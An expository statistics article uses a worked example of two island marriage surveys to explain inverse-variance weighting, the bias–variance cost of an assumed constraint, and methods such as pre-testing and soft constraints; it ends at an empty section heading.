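# Weighted versus simple averaging of estimates: what an assumed constraint gains, and what it costs when it is false

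## Counting married islanders: two estimates and one assumption

Combining estimates means getting one number from several uncertain ones. Physicists do it when several laboratories measure the lifetime of the same particle, medical researchers when several trials test the same drug, and economists when several models give different forecasts of next year's inflation. A simple average counts every estimate equally, while a weighted average gives more weight to the more precise estimates, which usually makes the margin of error smaller. When the estimates concern different quantities, though, weighting them by precision requires an assumption about how those quantities relate, for instance that they are equal. This assumption improves the answer without new data if it is true, but shifts the answer away from the truth if it is false.

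*Combining parameter values or p-values* (Lyons and Chapon, 2017) gives an example small enough to work by hand. Anthropologists want to know how many married people live on an island. Local custom requires that men interview the men and women interview the women, so they send two teams. Each team interviews a sample and scales up the result. The men's team estimates 10,000 ± 300 married men. The women's team, which has less money and a smaller sample, estimates 9,000 ± 900 married women.

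### Standard errors, and why variances add

The figure after the ± is the standard error, the typical size of an estimate's random error. If the first team repeated its survey many times, with a fresh sample of men each time, the results would scatter around the true number. The variance is the average of the squared errors, and the standard error is its square root. The variance is 300² = 90,000 for the men's survey and 900² = 810,000 for the women's. If the errors follow the usual bell curve, about two thirds of the results would fall within one standard error of the true number and about 95 percent within two. In practice, a team runs its survey once and calculates the standard error from the sample size and how much the answers vary. Variance is roughly inversely proportional to sample size, and the women's variance is nine times the men's, so the second team probably interviewed about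 a ninth as many people.

The obvious answer to the question is 10,000 + 9,000 = 19,000. Its standard error is less obvious. It is tempting to add 300 and 900, but that would be right only if both surveys always erred in the same direction. Lyons (2017), in *Practical Statistics*, a set of lectures that uses the same island, derives the correct rule for a difference of two measurements, and the argument for a sum is the same. Call the errors of the two surveys e₁ and e₂. The error of the total is e₁ + e₂, and its square is

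e₁² + e₂² + 2e₁e₂.

Over many repetitions, the first two terms average to the two variances. The last term averages to zero if the errors are independent, meaning that knowing the error in one survey doesn't help predict the error in the other, because positive and negative values of e₁e₂ then cancel on average. The variance of the total is therefore 90,000 + 810,000 = 900,000. Its square root is 949, which Lyons and Chapon round to 950, so the estimated total is 19,000 ± 950. This is the direct estimate, which assumes nothing about how the numbers of husbands and wives compare. Nearly all of its uncertainty comes from the women's survey. Even if the first team had counted every married man on the island without error, the total would still have an uncertainty of ± 900.

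Independence here means that the errors in the two estimates are unrelated, even though the numbers of married men and married women on an island are closely linked. The two teams draw their samples separately, so one team's sampling error has no effect on the other's. A shared mistake would break this independence. For example, if both teams scaled up their samples with the same outdated population register, their estimates would be both too high or both too low, and the true uncertainty of the total would exceed 950.

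### Imposing monogamy

Lyons and Chapon then assume that the islanders are monogamous, which makes the true numbers of married men and married women equal. The island's isolation matters too, because a husband working abroad would make the numbers unequal, just as a second wife would. Such an assumed relation between true values is called a constraint. Under this constraint, both teams have estimated the number of married couples, and the problem becomes how best to average 10,000 ± 300 and 9,000 ± 900.

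Give the first estimate a weight w and the second a weight 1 − w. As long as the weights sum to one, and both surveys are right on average, the weighted average is right on average too, whatever w is. The only thing left to choose by is the variance. Multiplying an error by w multiplies its square by w², so the variance of the weighted average is

w²σ₁² + (1 − w)²σ₂²,

where σ₁ and σ₂ are the two standard errors. With a little algebra this becomes

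(σ₁² + σ₂²)(w − w₀)² + σ₁²σ₂² / (σ₁² + σ₂²), where w₀ = σ₂² / (σ₁² + σ₂²).

Only the first term depends on w. It is a square, so it is never negative, and it equals zero only when w = w₀. Therefore w₀ is the only weight that minimizes the variance. Dividing the top and bottom of w₀ by σ₁²σ₂² shows that w₀ is proportional to 1/σ₁². The best weights are therefore the inverse-variance weights, which count each estimate in proportion to one over its variance.

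The same rule holds for any number of independent estimates. Moving a little weight from one estimate to another lowers the combined variance whenever the first has the larger product of weight and variance. The combined variance is therefore smallest when that product is the same for every estimate, which again makes each weight proportional to one over that estimate's variance. Lyons informally calls 1/σ² the information content of a measurement, and the information in the combination is the sum of the information in the individual estimates.

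For the islanders the variances are 90,000 and 810,000, a ratio of one to nine, so the men's survey gets a weight of 0.9 and the women's 0.1. The weighted average is 0.9 × 10,000 + 0.1 × 9,000 = 9,900 couples. Its variance is 90,000 × 810,000 / 900,000 = 81,000, which gives a standard error of 285. Other weights do worse:

| Weight on men's survey | Weight on women's survey | Estimated couples | Standard error |
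|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 10,000 | 300 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 9,900 | 285 |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 9,800 | 300 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 9,500 | 474 |
| 0 | 1 | 9,000 | 900 |

Each couple is two people, so doubling the estimated number of couples and its standard error gives a constrained estimate of 19,800 ± 570 married people. This standard error is 40 percent smaller than that of the direct estimate, and the reduction required no additional interviews.

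The simple average, in the fourth row of the table, is less precise than the men's survey alone. With two independent estimates, this happens whenever one standard error is more than √3 (about 1.7) times the other. Amherst College's *A Note on Weighted Averages* (2009) combines 10 ± 1 with 12 ± 2 and gets 10.4 ± 0.89; a simple average would give 11 ± 1.12, which is less precise than the first figure alone. *Combining Data with Different Errors* takes seven published values for the lifetime of the muon, a short-lived relative of the electron. The best of them have standard errors of 0.001 microseconds, and the weighted mean is 2.1970 ± 0.0006 microseconds. Equal weights would give ± 0.0011 on the same data, so including the five less precise experiments would have made the answer slightly worse.

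### Adding is not averaging, but the sums are related

Weighting by precision suits the muon measurements because they all concern one lifetime, and equal weights would waste information. The anthropologists measured two quantities, the number of married men and the number of married women, and wanted their sum. Since the two numbers may differ, each must be counted exactly once, as the direct estimate does. Counting the men 1.8 times and the women 0.2 times would give a wrong total on any island where the two numbers were unequal.

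Yet 1.8 and 0.2 are exactly what the constrained estimate uses. Doubling a weighted average with weights 0.9 and 0.1 gives

1.8 × 10,000 + 0.2 × 9,000 = 19,800.

The direct estimate has the same form with different multipliers, 1 × 10,000 + 1 × 9,000, which is twice the simple average of 9,500. So when the anthropologists choose between adding the two estimates and imposing monogamy, they are choosing between equal weights and inverse-variance weights. Multipliers of 1 and 1 are the only ones that give the right total on average for every possible number of husbands and wives. If the anthropologists assume monogamy, any two multipliers that sum to 2 give the right total on average, so they can choose the pair with the smallest variance, which puts most of the weight on the well-funded survey.

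For normally distributed data, Menke (2013), in *Mean of a Dataset with Distinct Variances*, lists the formulas' conditions as uncorrelated data, known variances and the same unknown mean. Lyons and Chapon give a deliberately ridiculous example of what can happen when the variances are not known. A detector counts cosmic rays for two weeks and records 100 ± 10 in the first week and 1 ± 1 in the second. (For counts of random events, the estimated standard error is the square root of the count.) Inverse-variance weights give a combined result of 2 ± 1. But the same detector ran for the same length of time each week, so if the true rate was constant, the two measurements were equally precise and the sensible answer is the simple average, 50.5 ± 5. The second count gets too much weight because a low count has a small estimated error. Lyons and Chapon point out that milder numbers, such as 100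 ± 10 and 81 ± 9, also pull the combined result down. This problem mostly doesn't affect the islander estimates, because the difference between ± 300 and ± 900 reflects the size of the samples far more than the numbers the teams happened to find.

### If the islanders are not monogamous

The anthropologists have assumed the remaining condition, that the two true values are equal. The ± 570 does not test this assumption, because the standard error of a weighted average depends only on the standard errors that go into it. Lyons and Chapon note that combining 0 ± 3 with another measurement of ± 3 gives an uncertainty of about 2 whether the other measurement is 1 or 7. Had the second team reported 5,000 ± 900 married women, the weighted average would have been 9,500 couples, still ± 285, although two results so far apart would make monogamy very hard to believe. The surveys actually differ by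 1,000, and the standard error of that difference is 950, because variances add for differences as they do for sums. Chance would often produce a gap of this size, about one standard error, on a monogamous island, but it would also often do so on an island with 2,000 more married men than married women. The data therefore do not settle whether the constraint is true, and the anthropologists need some other reason to believe it.

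The American Community Survey, a large annual survey by the US Census Bureau, produces separate estimates of married-couple households and of the householders' spouses living in them. The two totals should be equal, because each such household has one householder's spouse by definition. *Weighting and Estimation Research Methodology and Results From the American Community Survey* (Asiala, 2007) reports that the 2005 survey gave 57.1 million spouses but 55.2 million households. The raw responses agreed perfectly, so the gap came from the survey weights (here, the number of people or homes that each response stands for) rather than from sampling error. The Bureau had calculated these weights largely separately for persons and for housing units. From 2006 it adjusted the person weights to bring the two totals together, and *Evaluating Use of Family Equalization for American Community Survey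 Weighting Methodology* (Asiala, 2011) gives that year's estimates as 55.48 million spouses and 55.52 million households.

The Bureau wanted consistent tables, but the anthropologists wanted a smaller standard error, and the two aims can conflict. The Bureau had earlier tried a stricter method that gave householder and spouse the same weight in every record. Asiala explains that this method applied the corrections to all the other people in the sample, which increased the variances, and the Bureau gave it up. Even a constraint that is true by definition lowers the variance only if the method of imposing it takes precision into account.

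Monogamy on the island is a theory about behaviour and could be wrong. Lyons and Chapon say that if it is, the constrained answer will be biased. Bias is the average error of a method over many repetitions, which remains after random errors cancel. It is hard to notice because it may not affect how much the results vary. Lyons gives the example of a miscalibrated instrument, which can shift every reading by the same amount without changing their spread. If some men on the island had several wives, married women would outnumber married men, and a total based mainly on the men's survey would be too low on average.

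To compare a method that has more random error with one that may be biased, statisticians use the mean squared error (MSE), the average squared distance between the estimate and the truth. It equals the variance plus the square of the bias. The direct estimate is unbiased whatever the islanders' marriage customs, so its MSE is its variance, 900,000. The constrained estimate has a variance of 324,000, but if its assumption is false, its MSE also includes a squared bias. Whether the total stays below 900,000 depends on how much the numbers of married men and married women differ.

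## How much the constraint gains, and what it costs when it is false

The constrained estimate of the islanders' total is the direct estimate plus a single correction. Call the men's survey result x₁ and the women's x₂. The constrained estimate doubles their weighted average, so it equals 2wx₁ + 2(1 − w)x₂, where w = σ₂²/(σ₁² + σ₂²) is the inverse-variance weight on the men's survey. Rearranging gives

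constrained estimate = x₁ + x₂ + k(x₁ − x₂), where k = 2w − 1 = (σ₂² − σ₁²)/(σ₁² + σ₂²).

The correction is a fixed multiple, k, of the gap between the two surveys. For the islanders, k = 720,000/900,000 = 0.8 and the gap is 1,000, so the correction is 800 and the total rises from 19,000 to 19,800.

### Where the gain comes from

On a monogamous island, the true numbers of married men and married women are equal, so they cancel out of x₁ − x₂ and the gap of 1,000 is just e₁ − e₂, the difference between the two sampling errors. We can't tell from the gap alone which survey is wrong, but the noisier one probably contributed more. For bell-shaped errors, the best guess divides the gap in proportion to the variances, which are in the ratio of one to nine. The men's survey is therefore probably about 100 too high and the women's about 900 too low. This makes their total about 800 too low, so the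 correction adds 800.

If the two surveys were equally precise, the same reasoning would attribute half the gap to each. One estimate would be 500 too high and the other 500 too low, and these errors would cancel in the total. This matches the formula, in which k is zero when the variances are equal. An equality constraint therefore does not improve the estimate of the total in this case. It would still improve the estimate of the number of married men alone, reducing its standard error by a factor of √2.

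Write V for σ₁² + σ₂², the variance of the direct estimate. The constrained estimate has a variance of 4σ₁²σ₂²/V, so the constraint saves

V − 4σ₁²σ₂²/V = (σ₁² − σ₂²)²/V = k²V.

For the islanders, the constraint reduces the variance of the total by 0.64 × 900,000 = 576,000, from 900,000 to 324,000. The fraction removed is k², which depends only on the ratio of the two standard errors. If one is 1.5 times the other, the constraint reduces the standard error of the total by 8 percent. The reduction is 20 percent for a ratio of two, 40 percent for the islanders' ratio of three and 80 percent for a ratio of ten. The constrained standard error stays below 600 however imprecise the women's survey is, because under monogamy the anthropologists could always ignore that survey and double the men's estimate of 10,000 ± 300.

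### When the surveys share an error

The correction can only remove errors that show up in the gap. An error that raises both survey results by the same amount leaves x₁ − x₂ unchanged, so the constraint does nothing about it. If the errors have a correlation of ρ, the formulas become

k = (σ₂² − σ₁²)/(σ₁² + σ₂² − 2ρσ₁σ₂), variance saved = (σ₁² − σ₂²)²/(σ₁² + σ₂² − 2ρσ₁σ₂).

The denominator is the variance of the gap, which a positive correlation reduces. *Combination of measurements and the BLUE method* (Lista, 2016) gives the equivalent formulas for a weighted average of two measurements. When both weights are positive, it interprets the formulas as splitting each measurement's error into a shared part and an independent part, choosing the weights from the independent parts alone, and then adding back the shared variance.

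Suppose both teams used an outdated population register that accounts for ± 200 of the error in each survey. The variances of the independent errors are then 50,000 and 770,000. The direct estimate becomes 19,000 ± 990 and the constrained estimate 19,878 ± 590. The register alone contributes ± 400 to either total, which no assumption about marriage can reduce.

When ρ exceeds σ₁/σ₂, which is one third for the islanders, the less precise survey gets a negative weight and the best estimate lies outside the range of the two results. With ρ = 0.5, the constrained total would be 20,143, more than twice the men's estimate. Lyons and Chapon argue that this is reasonable because two strongly correlated measurements probably err in the same direction and the more precise one is probably closer to the truth, so the truth probably lies beyond the more precise one. Lista warns, however, that the calculated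 uncertainty then depends heavily on ρ, which researchers often know only roughly. A shared error of equal size in both surveys cannot make the weight negative, because its variance cannot exceed the men's total variance of 90,000. A negative weight would require a shared error that affected the women's survey more.

### The same correction in simulation and regression

The method works for any unbiased estimate Y, provided that there is some observable quantity Z whose true average is zero. Subtracting a multiple of Z gives Y − bZ, which is still right on average for every fixed b. Its variance is

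σ_Y² − 2bρσ_Yσ_Z + b²σ_Z²,

where ρ is now the correlation between Y and Z. The variance is smallest when b = ρσ_Y/σ_Z, and it then equals (1 − ρ²)σ_Y². For the islanders, Y is the sum of the surveys and Z is the gap between them. With independent surveys their correlation is −0.8, because the noisy women's survey pushes the sum and the gap in opposite directions. The variance falls to 1 − 0.64 = 0.36 of its original value, as before.

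In simulation work, Z is called a control variate. A Monte Carlo simulation draws many random scenarios and averages the results. For example, to price an option to buy a share, a program simulates many possible future share prices and averages the option's payoffs. The programmer can often calculate the model's average share price exactly. If the simulated prices average higher than that, the average payoff is probably too high as well, so the program subtracts a multiple of the excess from the average payoff.

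*Variance Reduction Techniques*, a textbook chapter on such methods, measures the benefit by how many times more simulation runs would have the same effect. A correlation of 0.95 has the same effect as about ten times as many runs, 0.90 as about five times, and 0.70 as about twice. By this measure, assuming monogamy has the same effect as about 2.8 times as many interviews in both surveys.

*Fewer simulations, sharper covariances* (2026) uses control variates to get more from computationally intensive simulations of how matter clusters in the universe. The controls come from the Zeldovich approximation, a model of the same process that needs much less computation. Their correlation with the simulations is extremely close to 1 on large scales but drops sharply at wavelengths of roughly 150 million light years. It is close to zero at shorter wavelengths, where the control brings almost no improvement.

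In practice, a programmer usually has to estimate b from the same simulated scenarios, and the corrected estimate is then no longer exactly unbiased (*An Introduction to Applied Probability and Stochastic Processes*, 2026). The anthropologists mostly avoid this problem because their weights reflect sample sizes. Their more serious problem is that they only believe the average gap is zero, whereas a programmer can know the true average of Z because it follows from the model. Similar cases have been studied in simulation research. Schmeiser, Taaffe and Wang (2001), in *Biased control-variate estimation*, allow the control's assumed average to be an approximation, which makes the result biased but possibly still useful. Glynn and Iglehart (1989), in *The Optimal Linear Combination of Control Variates*, derive the weights that minimize the MSE when the controls have a small bias that disappears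 as the simulation gets longer.

Economists use the same correction in regression, which estimates how an outcome depends on several variables. They may want to require, for example, that two coefficients are equal or that they sum to one. The method is called restricted least squares, and *Linear Model and Extensions* (2024) gives its formula:

β̂ᵣ = β̂ − (XᵀX)⁻¹Cᵀ{C(XᵀX)⁻¹Cᵀ}⁻¹(Cβ̂ − r).

Here β̂ lists the coefficients estimated without the constraint, β̂ᵣ lists those estimated with it, X is the table of data on the explanatory variables, and the constraint is Cβ = r. The last bracket is how far the unconstrained estimates miss the constraint. The matrices in front of it divide the covariance between each estimate and that miss by the variance of the miss, as b does above. In the islanders' case, the miss is the gap of 1,000, and the multipliers are 90,000/900,000 = 0.1 for the men and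 −810,000/900,000 = −0.9 for the women. The men's estimate therefore falls by 100 from 10,000 and the women's rises by 900 from 9,000, so both become 9,900.

In a Bayesian reading, probabilities describe what the anthropologists believe after seeing the surveys. If errors are normally distributed and the anthropologists had no prior opinion about either number, the total is 19,000 ± 949 and the difference between men and women is 1,000 ± 949, with a correlation of −0.8. If they then learn that the difference is exactly zero, 1,000 less than expected, the standard rule for updating correlated normal quantities raises the total by 0.8 × 1,000 and reduces its variance by 64 percent. The result is again 19,800 ± 570. Imposing the constraint therefore means being certain of monogamy before the surveys begin, so that no survey result could change that belief. A less certain belief would lead to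 a soft constraint, which applies only part of the correction.

### The bias and the break-even point

Now suppose the numbers of married men and married women differ by a discrepancy δ, which is positive when there are more men. The gap between the surveys averages δ instead of zero, and the correction averages kδ. Since the direct estimate is right on average, kδ is the bias of the constrained estimate.

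If there are truly 10,000 married men and 9,000 married women, δ is 1,000 and the bias is 800. The MSE of the constrained estimate is 324,000 + 800² = 964,000, compared with 900,000 for adding the surveys, so the constraint does slight net harm.

The stated uncertainty is a bigger problem. The constrained estimate's 95 percent interval extends 1.96 standard errors, or about 1,116, on either side. Because the estimate is 800 too high on average, the interval contains the true total only about 71 percent of the time, and this shortfall cannot be detected from the calculation. *Properties of Some Preliminary Test Estimators in Regression* (Bock, Yancey and Judge, 1972) derives the bias and variance of restricted least squares when the constraint is wrong by δ, and only the bias depends on δ.

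To find the point at which the constraint starts to do harm, put the gain and the cost together:

constrained MSE = V − k²V + k²δ² = V − k²(V − δ²).

The direct estimate has an MSE of V. If k is not zero, the constrained estimate has a smaller MSE exactly when δ² is less than V. With independent surveys, V is also the variance of x₁ − x₂, so the constraint lowers the MSE exactly when |δ| is less than the standard error of that difference. This standard error is the break-even discrepancy, and it is 949 for the islanders.

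The multiplier k has dropped out of the condition, so it affects the size of the anthropologists' gain or loss, but not which one occurs. The same condition applies to estimating the married men or the married women separately, because the constraint corrects each estimate by a multiple of the same gap. It also holds for correlated errors, if the standard error of the gap allows for the correlation. With the shared register error of ± 200, the break-even falls from 949 to 906.

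The constraint can reduce the MSE by at most 576,000, but the error it adds when false grows with the square of δ and has no upper limit. If the anthropologists used it on many islands with surveys like these, it would reduce the average MSE only if the average of δ² across the islands was below 900,000. If one island in ten had a discrepancy of 3,000 and the other nine were perfectly monogamous, the constraint would leave the average MSE unchanged.

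The economists Carlos Toro-Vizcarrondo and Dudley Wallace published this criterion for regression in 1968. They stated it using a quantity λ, which for a single constraint equals δ² divided by twice the variance of the gap, so the break-even point is λ = ½. With several constraints, λ adds up the discrepancies, each measured against its own uncertainty and adjusted for any correlation between them. If λ is at most ½, imposing all the constraints does not raise the MSE of any coefficient or any weighted sum of coefficients.

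That requirement is strict, since a researcher may accept a worse estimate of one coefficient in exchange for better estimates of the others. Wallace (1972), in *Weaker Criteria and Tests for Linear Restrictions in Regression*, proposed two looser criteria. One compares the total squared error of all the coefficients, and the other compares the errors in the regression's predicted outcomes. He also objected that the standard test of a constraint ignores the tradeoff between bias and variance. It checks whether the constraint is exactly true, but a user who wants a small error needs to know whether it is close enough to true. The theory first assumed independent errors with equal variance. McElroy (1977), in *Weaker MSE criteria and tests for linear restrictions in regression models*, extended the tests to large samples with errors that are correlated or have unequal variances.

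With more than one constraint, λ alone may not determine whether the constraints raise or lower the total squared error. Yancey, Judge and Bock (1973), in *Wallace's Weak Mean Square Error Criterion for Testing Linear Restrictions in Regression*, show that there can be a range of λ in which the result depends on which of the constraints is false.

Suppose the anthropologists survey a second island with standard errors of ± 100 and ± 300, assume monogamy on both islands, and want to minimize the sum of the two MSEs. If true, the assumption lowers the MSE by 576,000 on the first island and 64,000 on the second, or 640,000 in all. A discrepancy of 1,000 on either island adds 0.64 × 1,000² = 640,000 to the sum, which cancels that reduction. This discrepancy is 1.05 standard errors of the gap on the first island but 3.2 on the second. The break-even λ is therefore 0.56 if the first island is the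 exception and 5 if the second is. For λ between these values, whether the two constraints together help depends on which island is the exception.

### How much the data reveal about the discrepancy

The gap between the surveys, 1,000 ± 949, is also an estimate of δ, with a 95 percent interval from about −860 to 2,860. If δ is zero, the constraint reduces the MSE by 64 percent, but if δ is 2,860, the constraint makes the MSE about six times as large.

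The usual check is a consistency test, which rejects the constraint if a gap at least as large as the observed one would occur less than 5 percent of the time if δ were zero. For the islanders, the gap would have to exceed about 1,860 (1.96 × 949) for the test to reject the constraint, so the observed gap of 1,000 passes easily.

A false constraint usually passes the test too. At the break-even discrepancy, where the constraint starts to do harm, the gap divided by its standard error has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1, so it falls outside ±1.96 only about 17 percent of the time. This table gives the results for larger and smaller discrepancies, assuming normally distributed errors. The direct estimate has an MSE of 900,000 and 95 percent coverage in every row.

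| Discrepancy δ | Bias | Constrained MSE | True coverage of the 95% interval | Chance that a 5% test rejects the constraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 324,000 | 95% | 5% |
| 500 | 400 | 484,000 | 89% | 8% |
| 949 | 759 | 900,000 | 73% | 17% |
| 1,000 | 800 | 964,000 | 71% | 18% |
| 2,000 | 1,600 | 2,884,000 | 20% | 56% |
| 3,000 | 2,400 | 6,084,000 | 1% | 89% |

With a discrepancy of 2,000, the constraint more than triples the MSE, yet the test fails to detect it 44 percent of the time. With a discrepancy of 500, the constraint nearly halves the MSE, but the resulting interval is still too narrow. A constraint can therefore improve an estimate and still give a misleading standard error.

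The 17 percent figure doesn't depend on the islanders' numbers. Break-even is always one standard error of the gap, so two surveys of any precision would give the same figure. The result also applies well beyond surveys. *Another view of the ‘nearly true’ model* (2016), a statistics blog post, considers two estimates of the same quantity. One is valid under broad assumptions, while the other is more precise but relies on narrower assumptions that may be slightly wrong. The difference between the two estimates tests the narrower assumptions. If these hold and the second estimate is the most precise one they allow, the variance of the difference equals the variance saved, at least in large samples. For the islanders, the difference is the correction of 0.8 times the gap, and its variance is 576,000, which is also the variance saved. The second estimate breaks even when its squared bias equals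 the variance saved, so its bias is then one standard error of the difference used to test for it.

Toro-Vizcarrondo and Wallace suggested testing for net harm, which is more useful to know about but doesn't extract more information from the same surveys. A 5 percent test of whether |δ| exceeds the break-even would reject monogamy only if the gap were larger than about 2,510, so it is even more lenient than the usual test. It detects a discrepancy of 2,000 less than a third of the time.

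We can also estimate the change in MSE directly. The square of the gap averages δ² + V, so k² times (gap² − 2V) is an unbiased estimate of the constrained MSE minus the direct MSE. For the islanders it is 0.64 × (1,000,000 − 1,800,000) = −512,000, which favours the constraint. But this estimate has a standard deviation of about 815,000 if monogamy holds, and a larger one if it doesn't. Since the greatest possible gain is 576,000, the estimate is too noisy to be much use for a single island.

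Medical researchers face the same difficulty when they combine a small randomized trial with a large set of patient records. The trial gives an unbiased but imprecise estimate, while the records give a precise one that may be biased, for instance because doctors gave the treatment to healthier patients. In *Understanding the Risks and Rewards of Combining Unbiased and Possibly Biased Estimators*, Oberst, D'Amour and colleagues (2022) call the largest bias at which a combination still improves on the unbiased estimate alone the "bias threshold". By the algebra above, the threshold for inverse-variance weights is one standard error of the difference between the two estimates. If the standard error of a drug's estimated effect is 4 points in the trial and 1 point in the records, the records get 94 percent of the weight, and the combination improves on the trial alone as long as the records'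 bias is below √17, or about 4.1 points.

When the two estimates are independent, the only direct evidence about this bias is the difference between them, which includes the random errors of both. Oberst and colleagues point out that the bias is therefore at least as hard to estimate as the drug's effect. In the example, the trial measures the effect to within 4 points, while the difference between the two estimates measures the bias to within 4.1. Oberst and colleagues also cite a classic result that, for a single quantity with normally distributed errors, no method of combination beats the unbiased estimate at every possible bias. A method that adjusts to the data can limit the loss of accuracy, but it must still do worse than the trial alone for some values of the bias. Any decision to use the records therefore rests partly on outside knowledge, such as how doctors chose whom to treat.

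### Why larger samples can make a constraint harmful

Larger samples reduce random error, but they don't change the actual difference between the numbers of married men and married women. Suppose the island has 500 more married men than married women. With the original surveys, the constraint reduces the MSE from 900,000 to 484,000. If both teams then interview four times as many people, every standard error halves. The direct estimate's MSE falls to 225,000 and the break-even discrepancy falls to 474. The constrained estimate has a variance of only 81,000, but its bias is still 400, so its MSE is 241,000, which is now higher than the direct estimate's.

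The next table follows this island as both samples grow. It shows typical errors, meaning the square root of the MSE.

| Sample size, as a multiple of the original | Typical error, direct | Typical error, constrained | Chance that a 5% test rejects the constraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 949 | 696 | 8% |
| 4 | 474 | 491 | 18% |
| 16 | 237 | 425 | 56% |
| 36 | 158 | 411 | 89% |
| 100 | 95 | 404 | almost 100% |

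The two methods have the same typical error when the samples are 3.6 times their original size. Beyond that, the direct estimate keeps improving, while the constrained estimate's error never falls below its bias of 400. Larger samples also improve the consistency test, but at sixteen times the original size it still accepts monogamy 44 percent of the time, even though the constrained estimate's typical error is nearly twice that of the direct one. The risk of being misled is greatest with medium-sized samples, which are large enough for the constraint to do harm but too small for the test to detect a false constraint reliably.

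In general, the break-even discrepancy is proportional to 1/√n, where n is the sample size. Karamikabir and Arashi (2026), in *Restricted Nonlinear Shrinkage of High-Dimensional Residual Covariance Matrices in Multivariate Regressions*, find the same scale in the much more complicated problem of estimating how the errors in many related outcomes vary together. In their analysis, imposing q constraints reduces the error by an amount proportional to q/n but adds a penalty proportional to the squared discrepancy, so the constraints help only if the squared discrepancy is small compared with q/n. Their simulations, with 200 observations, 200 outcomes and five constraints, show the same pattern as the islander example. The constrained estimate does best when the discrepancy is near zero, but its error grows with the square of the discrepancy and eventually exceeds that of the unconstrained estimate.

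The anthropologists could also interview more women only. Because the women's original sample was about a ninth the size of the men's, quadrupling both samples needs 30 extra interviews for every woman in the original survey, while raising the women's sample to the size of the men's needs eight. The larger women's sample would bring both standard errors to 300 and the direct estimate to ± 424, which is better than the ± 474 from quadrupling both samples or the ± 570 from assuming monogamy with the original samples. Since the surveys would then be equally precise, k would be zero, and assuming monogamy would neither improve the total nor bias it.

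## Methods for using a constraint that may be false

The anthropologists can do something between adding the surveys and assuming exact monogamy. They can apply part of the correction, so that the total is

19,000 + c × 800.

The direct estimate has c = 0 and the constrained estimate has c = 1. Some methods fix c in advance, while others make it depend on the gap between the surveys, which is a rough guide to the discrepancy δ.

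### Testing the constraint first

A common method, which statisticians call a pre-test estimator, is to impose the constraint unless the data reject it. The islanders' gap of 1.05 standard errors passes the 5 percent test, so the anthropologists impose monogamy and report 19,800. If the gap had failed the test, they would have added the survey results. T. A. Bancroft began to study the estimator's properties in 1944, and Bock and colleagues remarked in 1972 that many of the researchers who used it did not seem to understand these properties.

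Oddly, the total jumps when the gap crosses the test's threshold. If the second team had reported 8,141 married women, the gap would have just passed the test and the total would have been 19,628. With 8,140, the gap would have failed and the total would have been 18,140, which is 1,488 lower.

Pre-testing also has a lower break-even discrepancy than always imposing the constraint. Bock and colleagues prove that, with one constraint, the pre-test estimator starts to do worse than the direct estimate between λ = ¼ and λ = ½, which for the islanders means a discrepancy between 671 and 949. With a 5 percent test, the break-even discrepancy is about 790. It is lower because, on a nearly monogamous island, the test rejects monogamy mainly when the surveys contain large errors, which is when the correction would have helped most.

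The test limits the damage from a large discrepancy because it then rejects the constraint almost every time. The worst case is an intermediate discrepancy of about 2,000, which the test often misses and at which the MSE is nearly twice that of the direct estimate. Changing the significance level only moves the method closer to always using the constraint or never using it. Bock and colleagues also cite a 1965 proof by Arthur Cohen that, under certain assumptions, some other method, which he did not identify, does at least as well as pre-testing at every discrepancy and better at some.

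### Assuming that the constraint is roughly true

A soft constraint replaces "δ is zero" with "δ is probably small". Suppose the anthropologists believe, before seeing the surveys, that δ follows a bell curve centred on zero with a standard deviation of τ. The gap is then the sum of a real discrepancy with variance τ² and a sampling error with variance V = 900,000. On average, only a share V/(V + τ²) of the gap is sampling error, and only sampling error calls for a correction, so

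c = V/(V + τ²), variance = V − k²V²/(V + τ²),

where k = 0.8 as before. With τ = 500, c is 900,000/1,150,000 = 0.78. The correction falls from 800 to 626, and the answer is 19,626 ± 670. The calculation treats the belief about monogamy as a third measurement, which found a difference of 0 ± 500 between married men and married women. Setting τ to zero gives the constrained estimate again, and a very large τ gives the direct estimate.

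Allowing for departures from the constraint increases the error only slightly when the constraint is true. On a perfectly monogamous island, the typical error is 593 with the allowance and 569 with the exact constraint. In return, the break-even discrepancy rises from √V to √(V + 2τ²), or from 949 to 1,183.

The ± 670 is correct whenever δ² averages τ² across islands like this one, even if the discrepancies are not normally distributed. When one island in ten has a discrepancy of 3,000 and the rest are monogamous, the exact constraint gains nothing on average, but a soft constraint with the matching τ of 949 applies half the correction and lowers the average MSE from 900,000 to 612,000. With a fixed c below 1, the error still grows with δ, though more slowly than under the exact constraint. If δ is 3,000, the soft constraint with τ = 500 has a typical error of 1,970.

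Choosing τ is the hard part because a single gap gives little information about it. Ishihara and Kurisu (2024), in *Shrinkage Methods for Treatment Choice*, face the same problem when deciding which groups of people should receive a treatment. Decisions based on each group's results alone are noisy, while making the same decision for every group ignores real differences. They pull each group's estimated effect part of the way towards the average, assuming that no group's true effect differs from the average by more than a stated amount. When groups differ moderately, this has a smaller worst-case loss than either alternative. They note, citing earlier work, that the bound cannot be chosen automatically from the data, so they also test their method with wrong bounds and find that it still performs fairly well.

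### Letting the gap set the size of the correction

If the anthropologists knew the size of δ, though not its sign, the best fraction would be c = V/(V + δ²). Using it always improves on the direct estimate, though only slightly when δ is large. Oberst and colleagues propose the simplest substitute for the unknown δ², which is the squared gap. For the islanders, this plug-in rule gives c = 900,000/(900,000 + 1,000,000) = 0.47 and a total of 19,379.

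The squared gap overstates δ² by V on average, so the rule is cautious. Its correction is largest, at 379, when the gap is one standard error. Beyond that, c falls faster than the gap grows, so the correction shrinks toward zero and the result approaches the direct estimate without the jump that a test produces.

Soft thresholding works differently. It attributes the gap to sampling error up to a fixed limit and treats only the excess as a real discrepancy. The economists Timothy Armstrong, Patrick Kline and Liyang Sun calculated which limit works best in *Adapting to Misspecification*, which appeared in *Econometrica* in November 2025, according to RePEc's *Patrick Kline*, an index of Kline's papers. Their August 2024 version includes a lookup table and an approximate formula for the limit, in standard errors of the gap:

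limit = 0.45 − 0.24 × ln(constrained variance / direct variance).

The islanders' variance ratio is 324,000/900,000 = 0.36, so the limit is 0.70 standard errors, or about 660 people. The steps are then:

1. Attribute 660 of the gap of 1,000 to sampling error, and the other 340 to a real difference between the numbers of married men and married women.
2. Multiply the 660 by k = 0.8, which gives a correction of about 530.
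3. Add the correction to the direct estimate, for a total of about 19,530.

The anthropologists would have applied the full correction if the gap had been below 660, but the correction would still have been 530 if the gap had been 5,000.

### How the methods compare

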